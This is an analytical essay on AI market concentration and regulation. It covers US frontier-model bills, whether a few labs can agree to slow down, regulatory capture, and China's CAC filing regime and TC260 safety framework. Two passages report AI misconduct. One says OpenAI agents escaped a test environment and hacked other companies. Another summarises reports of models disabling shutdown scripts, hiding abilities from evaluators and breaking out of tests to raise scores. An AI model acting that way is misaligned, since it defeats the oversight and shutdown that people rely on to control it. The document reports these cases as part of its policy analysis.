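| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in tiers by size in the July version | Undergo independent evaluation | Dangerous models |
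| MONITOR Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Undergo independent checks and get approval before release | Any release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Host government evaluators, meet federal standards, pay for unintended harm to third parties | Dangerous releases, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |

The drafters still have to decide how to choose the developers on the short list. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act covered frontier developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ArcaMax reported that developers above $500 million had to publish a safety framework. Revenue is easy to check but an imperfect guide to capability. DeepSeek earns only about $500 million a year from its models and has raised many times that from investors. A company in its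 position could train a frontier model and stay below the higher threshold.

The White House is also relying on the number of frontier developers being small. It has given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, a deadline that would be hard to enforce across sixty companies.

### Whether a few companies can agree to slow down

Each developer may be willing to slow down if the others do, but afraid to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated.

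Economists have a simple model of when a price-fixing agreement survives, and it gives a rough idea of why numbers matter. Suppose that *n* equal companies share the profits of a market. A company that cheats takes the whole profit for one period, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next period. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1/*n* in every period, or 1/(*n*(1 − δ)) in total, while cheating is worth 1. The agreement therefore holds only if:

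δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

For a group of three companies to hold together, each must value a dollar next period at 67 cents or more today. The threshold rises to 80 cents with five companies and to more than 98 cents with sixty, so a large group can hold together only if its members are extremely patient.

Cooperation may be harder to sustain in an AI race than in the model, which assumes that the other developers will notice cheating and can punish it by competing again. If a developer could gain a permanent lead by cheating for six months, the threat of renewed competition would not deter it, and even two companies might fail to cooperate. Resident evaluators would make cheating easier to notice, which is why Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

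The companies' employees have shown some willingness to pace AI development. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted Washington to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the signers included senior executives and worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, among other companies. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

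The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI backed the letter as a company. But the signers asked for the means to slow down if necessary, and did not commit their employers to doing so.

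In September, Amodei went further and called for an actual slowdown. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei was calling for restraint while Anthropic was winning the race. OpenAI says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single lab or company should decide the pace.

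Most of the action that followed came from Anthropic. It delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. It did not say that its rivals had agreed to do the same. On 29 November, the day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models. The leaders of a few companies can evidently endorse the same idea within days, but it is still unknown whether they can keep to a common limit.

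American competition law makes it harder for developers to attempt such a pact. The Sherman Act forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. Good intentions are not much of a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A pact is more workable among a few large developers, but it is also legally riskier, because antitrust enforcers have more reason to worry about an agreement between companies that hold most of the market.

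*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk may deter much less ambitious cooperation, such as joint safety tests and information sharing. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls a coordinated pause the hardest case. It quotes a market-leading developer as saying it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do too. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

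The government could instead set the pace of development. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could stop work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, describes four arrangements. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or share an auditor whose findings would bind them all. The law could also require them to run tests and pause if the results were bad, in which case they would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with their rivals. American companies can also lobby together for such a law, which helps explain why so many appeals for a slowdown go to Washington. But if the government sets the pace, the companies no longer have to agree, and the main advantage of having few of them is that there are fewer to inspect.

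Neither an agreement among American companies nor an American law would bind ByteDance or DeepSeek in China. While American developers wait, Chinese ones can catch up, and the companies that waited would have given up business for nothing if a Chinese rival then released an equally dangerous model. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He argues that the United States has time for reasonable precautions because it is ahead, and that it can protect its lead by restricting China's access to chips. This argument supports a delay of weeks or months better than one of years, and it depends on the restrictions working.

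Amodei also wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety. The White House has taken a small step toward one by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An agreement on the pace of AI development would be far more demanding, because it would have to cover about 24 developers of very large models in the two countries, and each government would need a way to check what the other's companies were doing.

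## The case that large corporations weaken their regulators

A government with only eight developers to inspect can still lose control of them if they help decide what its inspectors may ask and how much funding the inspectors get. Antimonopoly scholars and critics of the large technology companies think this is already happening in the United States. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies leading the change, and lists "capture of public infrastructure" among the dangers of their power.

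### Why a few firms organise more easily than many

The theory comes from two American economists. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member gets a bigger share of whatever the group wins. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something industries obtain from politicians in return for votes and money. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline onto the main American routes since its creation in 1938.

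Suppose that a laxer rule is worth $1 billion to an industry, and that lobbying for it costs $50 million. If the industry consists of five equal firms, each gains $200 million, so one of them can pay for the whole campaign and still come out $150 million ahead. If it consists of 100 equal firms, each gains only $10 million, and none will spend $50 million to get it. With *n* equal firms, one will pay alone if:

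$1 billion ÷ *n* > $50 million

This is true whenever there are fewer than 20 firms.

The hundred firms could split the cost, with each paying $500,000 to gain $10 million. But a firm that paid nothing would also benefit from the laxer rule, so each has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding. The public has the same problem on a larger scale. If the laxer rule cost Americans $3 billion, that would be about $9 each, and few people would write a letter to save $9.

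Small firms can also organise through trade associations, which limits the argument. An association offers its members benefits that outsiders can't get, such as legal advice or a say in technical standards, and pays its lobbyists from their fees. The United States has thousands of car dealers, for example, and many states forbid carmakers to bypass them by selling directly to the public.

Firms also differ in size. In the example, any firm that stood to get more than 5% of the benefit would pay for the lobbying alone, even in an industry of 100 firms. ByteDance earns about 37% of Chinese developers' model revenue, and a similar share of the benefit would be worth $370 million to it. So China's crowded industry also has companies large enough to lobby by themselves, although they have no competitive national elections to spend money on.

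### Lobbying and campaign money

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that corporate lobbying affects which issues legislators take up as well as how they vote on them. Large companies also lobby on taxes, labour law and other matters outside their own industry. Sometimes they only need to delay regulation. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments know too little to regulate a technology well when it is new, and by the time they know enough, its makers are powerful enough to stop them.

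American technology companies have often argued that regulating them would help China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, collected examples from before the chatbot boom. In 2018, a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021, a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in a paper that four competition bills would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials signed a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or otherwise linked to large technology companies.

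None of the four bills became law, but lobbying may not be the reason, since most bills fail. The Biden administration had already rejected the argument, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. Beijing also weakened the argument by punishing Alibaba and Tencent for monopolistic practices at the time.

The industry has since put large sums into elections. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light, nationally uniform AI rules. Meta set up its own campaign groups.

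A few donors provide most of the money, as Olson's theory would predict. But the theory assumes that all the firms want the same rule, and AI developers do not. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

### What regulators know and what they buy

A regulator that cannot check a developer's claims must either trust them or go without the information. Officials would normally turn to universities for an independent check. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge what developers say about frontier models. Cloud companies give some universities free computing, but researchers who use it then depend on the companies whose claims they may need to test.

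A lack of independent expertise can weaken a regulator even if nobody lobbies it. But the cost of compute and the secrecy of developers contribute more to this lack than the number of companies does, since sixty secretive developers would be no easier to check than six. Marciniak's article reviews other research and does not measure how often a lack of independent expertise has changed an official decision.

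The government is also a customer of some of these companies and depends on their services. Jernite and colleagues report that major federal agencies committed about $7 billion to cloud contracts in the 2022 fiscal year, much of it with the same few suppliers. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that these suppliers' systems do not work easily with one another, so an agency whose supplier failed could not quickly restart its software elsewhere. An agency that would need years to leave a supplier cannot credibly threaten to do so, and officials may hesitate to punish a company that runs their own computers.

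Dependence also gives the government some power, because the suppliers want the contracts. Jernite and colleagues describe how contract disputes and national-security designations put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which affected many companies that used their models. Which side has more power depends on which could more easily do without the other. An agency could switch to a rival's chatbot more easily than it could replace the cloud company that hosts its records.

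### The partnerships between cloud companies and developers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has studied how the cloud companies and the developers depend on each other. It can order companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024, it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers three partnerships. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

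In return, the cloud companies received ownership stakes or rights to a share of profits and revenue. At least one could advise its partner or hear of important decisions in advance. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. Anthropic, for example, reportedly agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, as much as Amazon had then promised to invest in it.

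The agreements also gave the cloud companies information that rivals did not have, including details of the developers' models, finances and customers. All three cloud companies develop AI models themselves, as the FTC noted, so each competed with the partner it had invested in.

FTC staff thought the partnerships might make it expensive for developers to switch cloud companies and leave less compute for others. One cloud company wrote internally in 2023 that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive startups of what they needed to build AI.

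The study did not find that anyone had broken the law, and the companies' documents ended in September 2024. Two commissioners voted to publish the study but objected to its section on possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation based on a quick, narrow study and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he also wanted the FTC to make sure that the companies did not control AI developers to protect themselves from competition. At least one restriction proved temporary. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but by the end of 2025 OpenAI had signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon.

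The FTC studied competition between companies rather than their influence over the government, so its report is only indirect evidence of capture. But Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, so a rule that reduces its profits also costs them money and gives them a reason to lobby against it. The study is also an example of a regulator's disadvantage in getting information, since Microsoft could learn about OpenAI's business through a contract, while the FTC had to issue legal orders and spend months collecting the answers.

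### What antimonopoly scholars propose

Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that ordinary competition law can solve these problems. The government or a rival has to sue one company at a time, often after years of harm, and the Supreme Court has made several kinds of case hard to win. For instance, a company that accuses a rival of selling below cost to drive it out of business must also show that the rival could later recover its losses.

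They would rather set rules in advance, as governments have done for railways, telephones and electricity:

- **Structural separation** would stop a cloud company from also owning businesses that build on its cloud, such as AI models and apps. In 1906, Congress similarly banned railways from carrying most goods made by companies in which they had a stake.
- **Non-discrimination rules** would make cloud companies serve all customers on equal, published terms.
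- **Interoperability rules** would make it easier to move from one cloud company to another, much as people can now keep their phone number when they change networks.
- **A public option** would be a government-run cloud service that competes with the private ones.

They also want government subsidies to go to newcomers instead of the companies that already dominate.

Separation would suit a weak regulator best. An official can check whether Amazon owns a model developer much more easily than whether Amazon treats every developer fairly. Enforcing equal treatment also depends on complaints from customers, who may be afraid to annoy the company that hosts their business.

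A public cloud could make the government less dependent on its suppliers only if the government owned the computers. The National Science Foundation's plan for a shared national AI research service included commercial cloud computing, which could leave the government more dependent on the same companies.

None of this would do much to shrink the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic would still earn tens of billions of dollars a year after a separation and could lobby as much as before. And if the theory is right about how much influence large companies have over Congress, Congress will not vote to break them up. Narechania and Sitaraman propose acting early, while the companies are still weak enough to lose a political fight. They argue that the industry's basic structure is stable enough to regulate even though the technology changes quickly.

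DeepSeek tested that claim in early 2025. Sitaraman writes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the small Chinese company matched or beat the American giants with a fraction of their resources. This is better evidence against a permanent monopoly in models than against one in chips or cloud computing, which DeepSeek also has to buy or build.

Another possible response to capture is to avoid having a single regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A company would then have to influence several bodies instead of one agency. But it would also choose which body oversees it, so the bodies might compete for developers by being lenient.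 The proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a body's licence, but companies would then have a reason to lobby the officials who grant licences.

### Whether concentration causes industry-led policy

Jernite and colleagues cite Allan and Nahm's *Strategies of Green Industrial Policy* (2024) to link concentration with industry-led policy, but the study did not measure concentration. Allan and Nahm compared nine policies in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States by whether the government set precise targets, and whether officials or companies made the main decisions about investment and technology.

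Governments tended to avoid precise targets when the technology was uncertain. They tended to let companies decide when the country had an established industry, and to take charge when they had to build one from nothing. Britain, for example, had little offshore wind industry, so a public body invested alongside the developers. For carbon capture, the government set targets and offered money but expected companies to lead, because oil and gas firms already had most of the skills and suppliers.

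China changed its approach to electric cars. From 2009, it subsidised those that met detailed technical standards, and their batteries had to come from an approved list of mainly Chinese makers. Once those battery makers had caught up with foreign ones, China began to replace the subsidies with a system of credits. Carmakers had to earn credits equal to 10% of their sales in 2019, rising to 18% in 2023, but could choose what kinds of electric car to build.

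By this reasoning, an honest American government would also let companies lead on AI, because the industry is well established and nobody knows how the technology will develop. But an established industry usually has experienced lobbyists. Britain's government let oil companies lead, and either their useful skills or their considerable political influence could explain why.

Policy could also cause concentration. A government that leaves decisions to companies and buys mostly from the largest ones helps them grow. Jernite and colleagues describe something like this in the United States, where grants and partnerships go most easily to the companies that already control the main platforms.

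Allan and Nahm assume that officials are trying to solve practical problems, and they chose their cases to develop a theory rather than to test it against lobbying as a rival explanation. They expected the European Union to take charge of building a hydrogen industry, but it left most investment decisions to companies, and its official list of 750 projects came directly from an industry group. Allan and Nahm attribute this to the EU's weak institutions, but the list could also be evidence of capture. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a case in which an industry lost political influence while its technology and maturity stayed much the same.

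### Whether strict rules can also be capture

An industry may want strict rules if those rules keep out new competitors, as the established airlines did in Stigler's example. Suppose every AI developer had to pay for a $5 million audit each year. That is about 0.01% of OpenAI's $40 billion revenue, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. OpenAI might support the audit simply because it would hurt the start-up more.

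David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. There is some reason for suspicion, since Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies, the plan would make frontier development slower and more expensive for everyone, and Amodei also wants to restrict the supply of chips to Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

But the plan would be a poor way to keep out small companies, because it covers only frontier developers. The start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay nothing until it had trained a frontier model, and by then it would have spent far more on compute. If the rules cost a company like DeepSeek $100 million a year, that would be less than 1% of what it reportedly raised in its second funding round. The plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, and a compulsory wait before using a new model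 for research would hurt the developer with the best model most.

If both lax and strict rules count as capture, the accusation fits any law that a company supports. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that someone alleging capture should say what rule would serve the public, show that the actual rule departs from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry helped to bring this about. Amodei is certainly trying to influence the law, but Sacks would also have to show that the public would be better off without the tests and audits, which is harder. Supporters of light regulation have to meet the same standard, since investors in AI companies also profit from fewer rules.

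### Defeats for the industry

The midterm elections of November 2026 are the best recent evidence against the idea that large AI companies can buy the rules they want. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the policy publication Transformer, judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups supporting safety rules did well. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and higher electricity bills, which they blamed on data centres. Voters may have cared more than Olson's theory would suggest because a higher electricity bill is easier to notice than a $9 share of a national cost.

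The result is weaker evidence about the power of money than it first appears. Transformer also found that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The margins were so wide that many candidates would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Anthropic's donation also meant that AI money supported both sides, and companies can still lobby the winners. Transformer thought that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

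The industry's supporters have also repeatedly failed to get Congress to override state AI laws. A company that operates nationwide would rather follow one federal law than fifty state laws, especially if the federal one is weak. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for several large technology companies supported the ban, while Amodei opposed it. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year.

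In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Even the FRONTIER Act, whose first version would have overridden state laws, now leaves stronger state laws in place.

Companies have had more success softening state laws than abolishing them. In 2024, after opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits of the largest models. The law California passed a year later relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations of its frontier AI law, but the governor negotiated the maximum down to $3 million before signing the bill. Illinois, however, has since required independent audits.

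## The case that state direction makes many firms governable

Most American proposals cover only certain developers, so a company just below the threshold is exempt. China's regulators mostly avoid that problem because any company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to satisfy the CAC first, whether it is ByteDance or a start-up with ten employees. The state therefore does not have to guess which firms will matter. More firms mean more work for officials, but they can all be regulated under the same rule.

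Having many firms may even give the state more power over each of them. If the CAC refuses to approve one chatbot, people can use another, so the refusal hurts the company badly but has little effect on the public. The US government would find it much harder to do without OpenAI or Anthropic. Jernite and colleagues describe Chinese policy as assuming many viable competitors, instead of governing mainly through a few private companies.

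This reasoning works better for start-ups than for giants. No rival could quickly replace ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. If ByteDance obeys the CAC, it is probably because the state is powerful enough to have cancelled Ant Group's $37 billion share sale, not because ByteDance has many competitors.

Companies also have some say in the rules. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, notes that regulators softened their 2023 proposals on generative AI under industry pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, attributes China's AI rules to a long back-and-forth in which Xi Jinping and other top leaders gave only general guidance.

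### The 2023 Interim Measures

The legal basis for the gate is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt universities, companies and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

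Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The phrase comes from China's rules on online content and means roughly that a service could influence what many people think or help them organise. In practice, this includes nearly all public chatbots and image generators.

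The Measures also impose continuing duties on developers, who must use lawfully sourced training data and get consent for personal information unless another legal ground applies. They are responsible for their models' output, which must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report it. Under Article 19, inspectors can require an explanation of where the training data came from and how workers labelled it, but they must keep trade secrets confidential.

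Article 17 does not clearly require approval before launch. It refers developers to a filing procedure that the CAC introduced in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. That procedure let a company file up to ten working days after its service began. Officials turned it into a check before launch mainly by changing how they applied it. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," a Chinese lawyer says in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The piece is by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed several lawyers in 2024 about guiding AI companies through the process.

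### A filing, step by step

A Shanghai start-up that has trained its own chatbot has to file twice, according to a guide for lawyers by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. It first submits an algorithm filing to the central CAC in Beijing, giving its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the information it intends to publish. This step is largely a formality, and a product without generative AI needs nothing more.

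The start-up then makes a much harder filing, the generative AI filing, to the CAC's Shanghai office. According to Jernite and colleagues, it must disclose the model's size and architecture and its core logic for retrieving and generating content. It must also list the sources of its training data, show that they are legal, describe how it filtered out harmful material, and report the ratio of domestic to international data. Bit Wise lists five attachments: a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for workers who label data, a list of blocked keywords, and the questions used to test the model.

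For the self-assessment, developers follow a technical document from February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and a draft national standard from May 2024 that largely repeats it. According to *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* by Bit Wise, the draft lists 31 risks in five categories, with the most demanding tests for politically sensitive content.

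The start-up needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it must update every month as censorship instructions change. Some questions test whether the model gives acceptable answers. Others test whether it refuses when it should, and the model must refuse more than 95% of these.

The start-up must also keep a record of how it obtained each set of training data, such as a licence for open data or a contract for purchased data. It can hire an outside agency to run the tests, but almost every company runs its own. The draft does not require testers to try to trick the model by rephrasing a forbidden question. A dishonest developer could probably also conceal some of its training data.

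The authorities therefore also run their own tests. The start-up gives officials accounts to use the chatbot before its public release. If they dislike its answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. Nobody outside the process knows exactly what they ask, though everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected political content to come first. The interviewees disagreed about who does the testing. Some thought provincial offices did it, while others thought those offices only forwarded the documents to Beijing. Some lawyers had heard that the CAC paid outside agencies to do it.

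The process usually takes two to five months, according to Qian, or two to three if the company is offering someone else's model unchanged. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the start-up can launch its chatbot. The company must display its filing number prominently, link to the public record and explain in general terms how its algorithm works. The Shanghai office announces the approval, and the central CAC periodically adds these approvals to a national list.

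Officials stay in touch with the company after the launch. The draft standard also calls for a new assessment after an important update, but it does not define "important". In practice, few developers refile when they release a new version.

### Whether a filing is really a licence

Scholars have disagreed about whether this system amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought that regulators were treating registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. If a company cannot launch until officials are satisfied with its product, it needs their permission, even if the process is called registration.

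It is harder to tell how strict the officials are, because they publish only successful filings. The Chinese technology site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that 137 of them, about 45%, had completed a filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned to offer them to the public. If none of those had filed, the share among the other 245 would be 56%. Many of the others without a completed filing could have been waiting, aimed at business customers, or stuck in repeated rounds of testing. A developer whose model falls short can always change it and try again.

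By August 2024, a year after the Measures took effect, 190 models had completed the process. If each had required a month of full safety testing by a team of ten inspectors, as in the earlier example, China would have needed 16 teams, or 160 inspectors. The CAC does less work per model because developers do most of the testing, and provincial offices can share the rest. Checking whether a chatbot avoids forbidden topics is also much easier than checking whether it could help someone build a weapon.

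Even so, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up, and that it was considering the full process only for high-risk models. The agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised that August to streamline filing and reduce its cost to companies. If the CAC did reserve its full tests for high-risk models, it would have to decide in advance which models those are, as American regulators must. Screening every company's models postpones that decision, but a regulator that wanted to test models thoroughly would probably still have to make it.

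### Plans, funds and computing centres

Filing affects what companies offer to the public more than what they choose to build. The state uses plans, money and infrastructure to influence what they build.

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. The plan mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous one, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. It binds government bodies, not private companies. Ministries and local governments must arrange how to carry it out, keep their economic policies consistent with it, and give its main projects priority for central funds. A separate strategy from August 2025, "AI Plus", aims for at least 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

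The plan affects private developers mostly through money. The national AI fund, which raised its capital from state-owned enterprises, has invested mainly in chips and computing infrastructure. Provinces that want national capital usually have to add their own. In November 2025, the central government allocated 500 billion yuan ($70.3 billion) to a financing scheme for technology and urban renewal projects. AI companies that borrow to replace equipment can get a subsidy worth 1.5% of the loan.

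State ownership also gives the government influence. State-owned companies answer to special commissions that act for the government as shareholder. In February 2026, the central commission called on its companies to invest more in computing power. The state can also buy a stake in a private developer, as the national AI fund did with DeepSeek. Lin reports that DeepSeek had favoured state-backed investors who could provide access to computing power, more because it was short of chips than because of government pressure. A developer that depends on the state for computing power has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the state's shareholding is small.

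The best-known infrastructure programme, "East Data, West Computing", began in 2022. The planning commission designated eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters so that companies in the crowded east could use cheaper land and electricity in the west. State-owned operators build some of the centres. China Mobile, for instance, runs one in Chengdu where other state-owned companies can store data and train models.

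These hubs give officials less control over the leading developers than their number suggests. Guizhou, a western province, has more than fifty data centres, but American Affairs estimates that its AI computing capacity is about a quarter of what xAI controls at one site in Memphis. Private companies such as Tencent and Baidu own some of Guizhou's centres, and Alibaba and ByteDance lead the AI cloud market. State-owned compute probably matters most to start-ups, universities and other state-owned companies.

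### Competition law

The claim that no company is large enough to resist state direction depends partly on competition law. China revised its Anti-Monopoly Law in 2022 to cover digital platforms, and the law now forbids companies to use data, algorithms, technology, capital or platform rules to monopolise a market. Regulators can also examine mergers below the usual size thresholds, which matters in AI because a start-up may have almost no revenue when a large company buys it.

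A 2025 revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers companies' conduct on and towards platforms, whether or not they dominate a market. According to Jernite and colleagues, it bans training AI products on data scraped from platforms and using AI to fake products or traffic. It can also apply to conduct abroad. The scraping ban could work against the aim of keeping markets open, because ByteDance and Tencent have enormous amounts of their own users' data, and a start-up that cannot scrape it has to buy data or do without.

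Enforcement has depended more on officials than on judges. In a case that predates these revisions, the security company Qihoo 360 sued Tencent for blocking its software. The court rejected the claim, finding that users could easily switch between rival services. Regulators were stricter with Alibaba, ordering it to open its data, payment system and apps to others. In 2024, the Supreme People's Court confirmed that companies can form an illegal cartel by coordinating through algorithms, but few cases have tested this.

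Despite the law, a few very large firms still dominate consumer apps and earn most of the revenue from models.

### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The filing rules date from a time when regulators worried mainly about what chatbots might say. China's newer thinking about AI agents and loss of human control appears in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the framework on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies.

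SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the 2025 version refined the list of risks and introduced principles for grading them. Version 3.0 mainly adds an annex on managing the risks of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The framework covers agents that misuse passwords or permissions, misunderstand what a user wants, or act on false information an attacker has planted in their memory. It also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision.

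TC260 takes loss of control over AI seriously. In the preface, it warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement and asks whether it could develop faster than people can predict and control. In a separate box, it describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

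China's AI Security Governance Framework is voluntary. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement of version 3.0, presents it as a way to build consensus and handle risks better. In *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, the law firm Haynes Boone described the first version (2024) as "non-binding yet helpful".

Documents like this can still gain force later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls version 2.0 a "standards roadmap", and even voluntary standards can matter. The draft standard behind the security self-assessment was only a recommendation, but NetEase, a technology company that helps developers comply, found that provincial offices often demanded higher scores than the draft did. It advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%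 instead of 95%.

Warnings can also be dropped when guidance becomes a standard. The February 2024 technical document told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. The draft standard published three months later left this out. The agent annex in 3.0 could be dropped in the same way, particularly if companies complain about the cost of complying.

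### The general AI law that China does not have

China has no general AI law, although its government has been planning one for years. In June 2023, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of sending a draft to the legislature, according to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. Legal scholars have also published drafts. A 2023 model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would have required permits for listed risky uses of AI and a simple filing for the rest, and Zhejiang University proposed another law in October 2026.

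Officials spoke more urgently about AI legislation in 2026. In the spring, the justice minister promised to speed up research on it. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the planning commission said that the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and on rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remarks and noted that China still had no national AI law. Three days later, the legislature's standing committee passed laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica, but none on AI. It also ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

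The lack of a general law helps regulators. The CAC could turn registration after launch into a check before launch without waiting for legislators. Few American agencies could do that without ending up in court. But companies face procedures that can change within months and differ from one applicant to the next. Without a general law, the Interim Measures are the main rules on generative AI, and they do not apply to a model that a developer uses only internally.

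Strict enforcement is not guaranteed either. Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese policy tightens when leaders feel confident about the country's technology and economy, and loosens when they feel behind. Officials could relax the filing process as quickly as they could tighten it.

### Provinces that back their own champions

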